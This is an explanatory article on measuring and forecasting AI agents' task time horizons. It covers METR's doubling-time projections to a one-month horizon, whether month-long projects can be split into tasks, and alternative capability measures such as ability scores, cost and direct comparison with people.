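Nguyen and Fithian propose two plots for detecting such changes. The first, a time-to-difficulty conversion plot, shows each task as a point. The horizontal axis is human time, and the vertical axis is difficulty, inferred mainly from the AI models' results. If the points rise steadily from left to right, human time predicts difficulty well. If they form a flat band, tasks of quite different lengths are about equally hard for AI.

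The second plot shows the success rates of successive AI models by release date, with a separate line for each task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Evenly spaced lines mean each step up in length makes tasks harder by a similar amount. In TH1.1, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so a model that moves from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one has improved only slightly.

For TH2, researchers could add lines for 64 and 256 hours. If these were very close together, a jump in horizon from 64 to 256 hours would be much less impressive than a fourfold increase sounds. If they were unusually far apart, the horizon could stay below 256 hours for a long time while the models kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian warn that checks on a straight-line model won't detect such changes.

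These plots can't show whether the durations are right. If a suite listed some tasks at 40 hours and others at 160, but all of them took about 80, the conversion plot would show a flat stretch caused entirely by bad estimates. Only timing people on some of the tasks could distinguish this from a real change in difficulty.

### The projection to one month

Kwa and colleagues projected when models would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The calculation is simple. In early 2025, the best model's horizon was about one hour. Getting from there to 167 hours takes

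log₂(167) ≈ 7.4 doublings,

which at 7 months each is about 52 months and gives a date in mid-2029. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of the paper, gives a range of 2027 to 2031.

The projection assumes that the horizon keeps growing exponentially. METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would reach infinity on a particular date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. The lack of slowing is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out, because early growth looks much the same whether or not it later levels off.

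With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same starting point gives a date in spring 2027, about two years earlier. The next table repeats the calculation starting from more recent horizons.

| Starting horizon | Starting date | Date of one-month horizon, doubling every 7 months | Date of one-month horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (lower end for Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | End of 2028 | Summer 2027 |
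| 12 hours (estimate for Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| 66 hours (upper end for Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | Late 2026 | Mid-2026 |
| 40 hours (TH2) | November 2026 | Early 2028 | Mid-2027 |

The original central date of mid-2029 now looks too late, since extrapolating from the latest figure gives early 2028 even at the slower rate. If the recent rate continues, mid-2027 seems the best single estimate. The upper end for Opus 4.6 already looks too high, because no model was close to a one-month horizon in November 2026, at least as measured by TH2.

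A slowdown could still delay the date. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that growth in early 2026 was tenfold per year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could no longer increase that share so quickly. The 3.6-month figure from November shows no slowdown yet.

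Forecasts for much shorter periods have also missed. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After seeing the results for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The horizon reported in November was a working week, which is about her original 80th percentile and well below her revised guess. The change of task suite may explain some of the difference, but errors of a factor of two within a year seem normal.

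The one-month date is also for a 50% success rate. If models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a fifth as long, they will reach 80% on month-long tasks about 2.3 doublings later. That would move the date from mid-2027 to early 2028 at the faster doubling rate, and from early 2028 to mid-2029 at the slower one.

### Whether a month of work is one task

METR counts a piece of work as one task only if people can't easily split it into independent parts. Finding facts scattered through ten million words doesn't qualify as a long task, since many people could each search a section. Most work that takes an hour or so meets this rule. Cotra gives the example of fixing one failing test, where each action depends on what the programmer has just learned. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but the parts still affect each other.

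A team can often finish a month-long software project faster than one person can. For an online shop, one programmer can build the checkout while another builds the page for managing stock. Cotra suspects that many projects lasting several months are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size, with some agents planning the work and others doing the parts.

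She doubts this would fully work. People on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project into parts that need no such understanding might take two months. Some work may also be impossible to divide, such as a mathematician's year-long attempt to prove a conjecture. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could write far more plans and notes than a human team would.

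Splitting also demands much greater reliability. Suppose a project has ten independent parts and fails if any of them does. An agent with an even chance on each part would complete the whole project about once in a thousand attempts. To have an even chance on the whole project, it would need a success rate on each part of

0.5^(1/10) ≈ 93%.

If tests can detect a failed part, the agent can retry it, so a much lower success rate is enough. Splitting a long project therefore helps most when somebody can check the parts separately.

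People also learn during a long task, so its duration depends on how many people share it. Suppose one person would spend 167 hours on a project, with 20 hours spent learning the code and 147 on other work. If ten people each learn the code and split the other work equally, they finish in about 35 hours but spend 347 hours in total. One could reasonably describe the project as taking 35, 167 or 347 hours.

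METR's durations describe how long a task takes someone with little context, such as a new contractor. That person is still a newcomer at the end of a one-hour task, but by the third week of a month-long task they may know the code almost as well as a maintainer. A one-month horizon would therefore mean that an agent can match both the newcomer's first day and their much faster later work. An agent that forgets what it learned, or keeps poor notes, could do well at first and badly on the rest.

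A colleague of Cotra's at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. In the example this is 35 hours, much less than one person would need, because the team can divide some of the work. Team time therefore also distinguishes a large but easily divided project from one that depends on a long chain of discoveries. But timing a whole team would cost even more than timing one person, so team time would almost always have to be estimated.

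### Alternatives to hours

Researchers can avoid human durations by reporting an agent's ability, α in Nguyen and Fithian's formula. Its value depends mainly on which tasks the agent solves and which tasks other agents solve. In this model, an improvement that raises the chance of success from 25% to 50% on one task raises it from 50% to 75% on an easier one. Ability scores therefore show how much better one agent is than another, which a ranking does not. Nguyen and Fithian use human times to fit the model, but researchers can also estimate ability without them.

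After rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The general shape of METR's trend therefore doesn't depend much on expressing ability in hours. But the rescaling used METR's horizons, so the match is no evidence that the hours are right.

Few people know what ability scores mean. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another such score, can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't need human completion times, but readers can't use it to judge whether an agent could do a particular week-long job. A time horizon seems to let them judge this directly, so an error in the task durations matters a lot.

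Time horizons can also exaggerate the practical difference between models. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, but Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and nearly three times o3's. A member of the team that built METR's suite replied that doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily make an assistant twice as useful. People would step in half as often, but each problem would take longer to fix because the agent would have written more code. The commenter guessed that people might work only about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer than the horizon.

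Cost is easier to understand than ability, and a client who has paid for a finished project knows its price even if nobody recorded the hours. But prices also depend on the trade, the country and how badly the client needs the work, and in SWE-Lancer they had no significant correlation with o1's success. For a task nobody has paid for, a researcher would have to multiply an estimated duration by an hourly rate, and the cost would be wrong by the same factor as the estimate.

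Researchers don't need to know how long a task takes if they compare an agent's work directly with a person's. Graders can judge which result is better without knowing who produced it, even for open-ended work such as designing an evaluation. This suits long tasks particularly well, because graders can compare what people produce in a week even if they don't finish the project. The comparison applies only to the people who took part and the time they had, and researchers would still have to pay them for that week.
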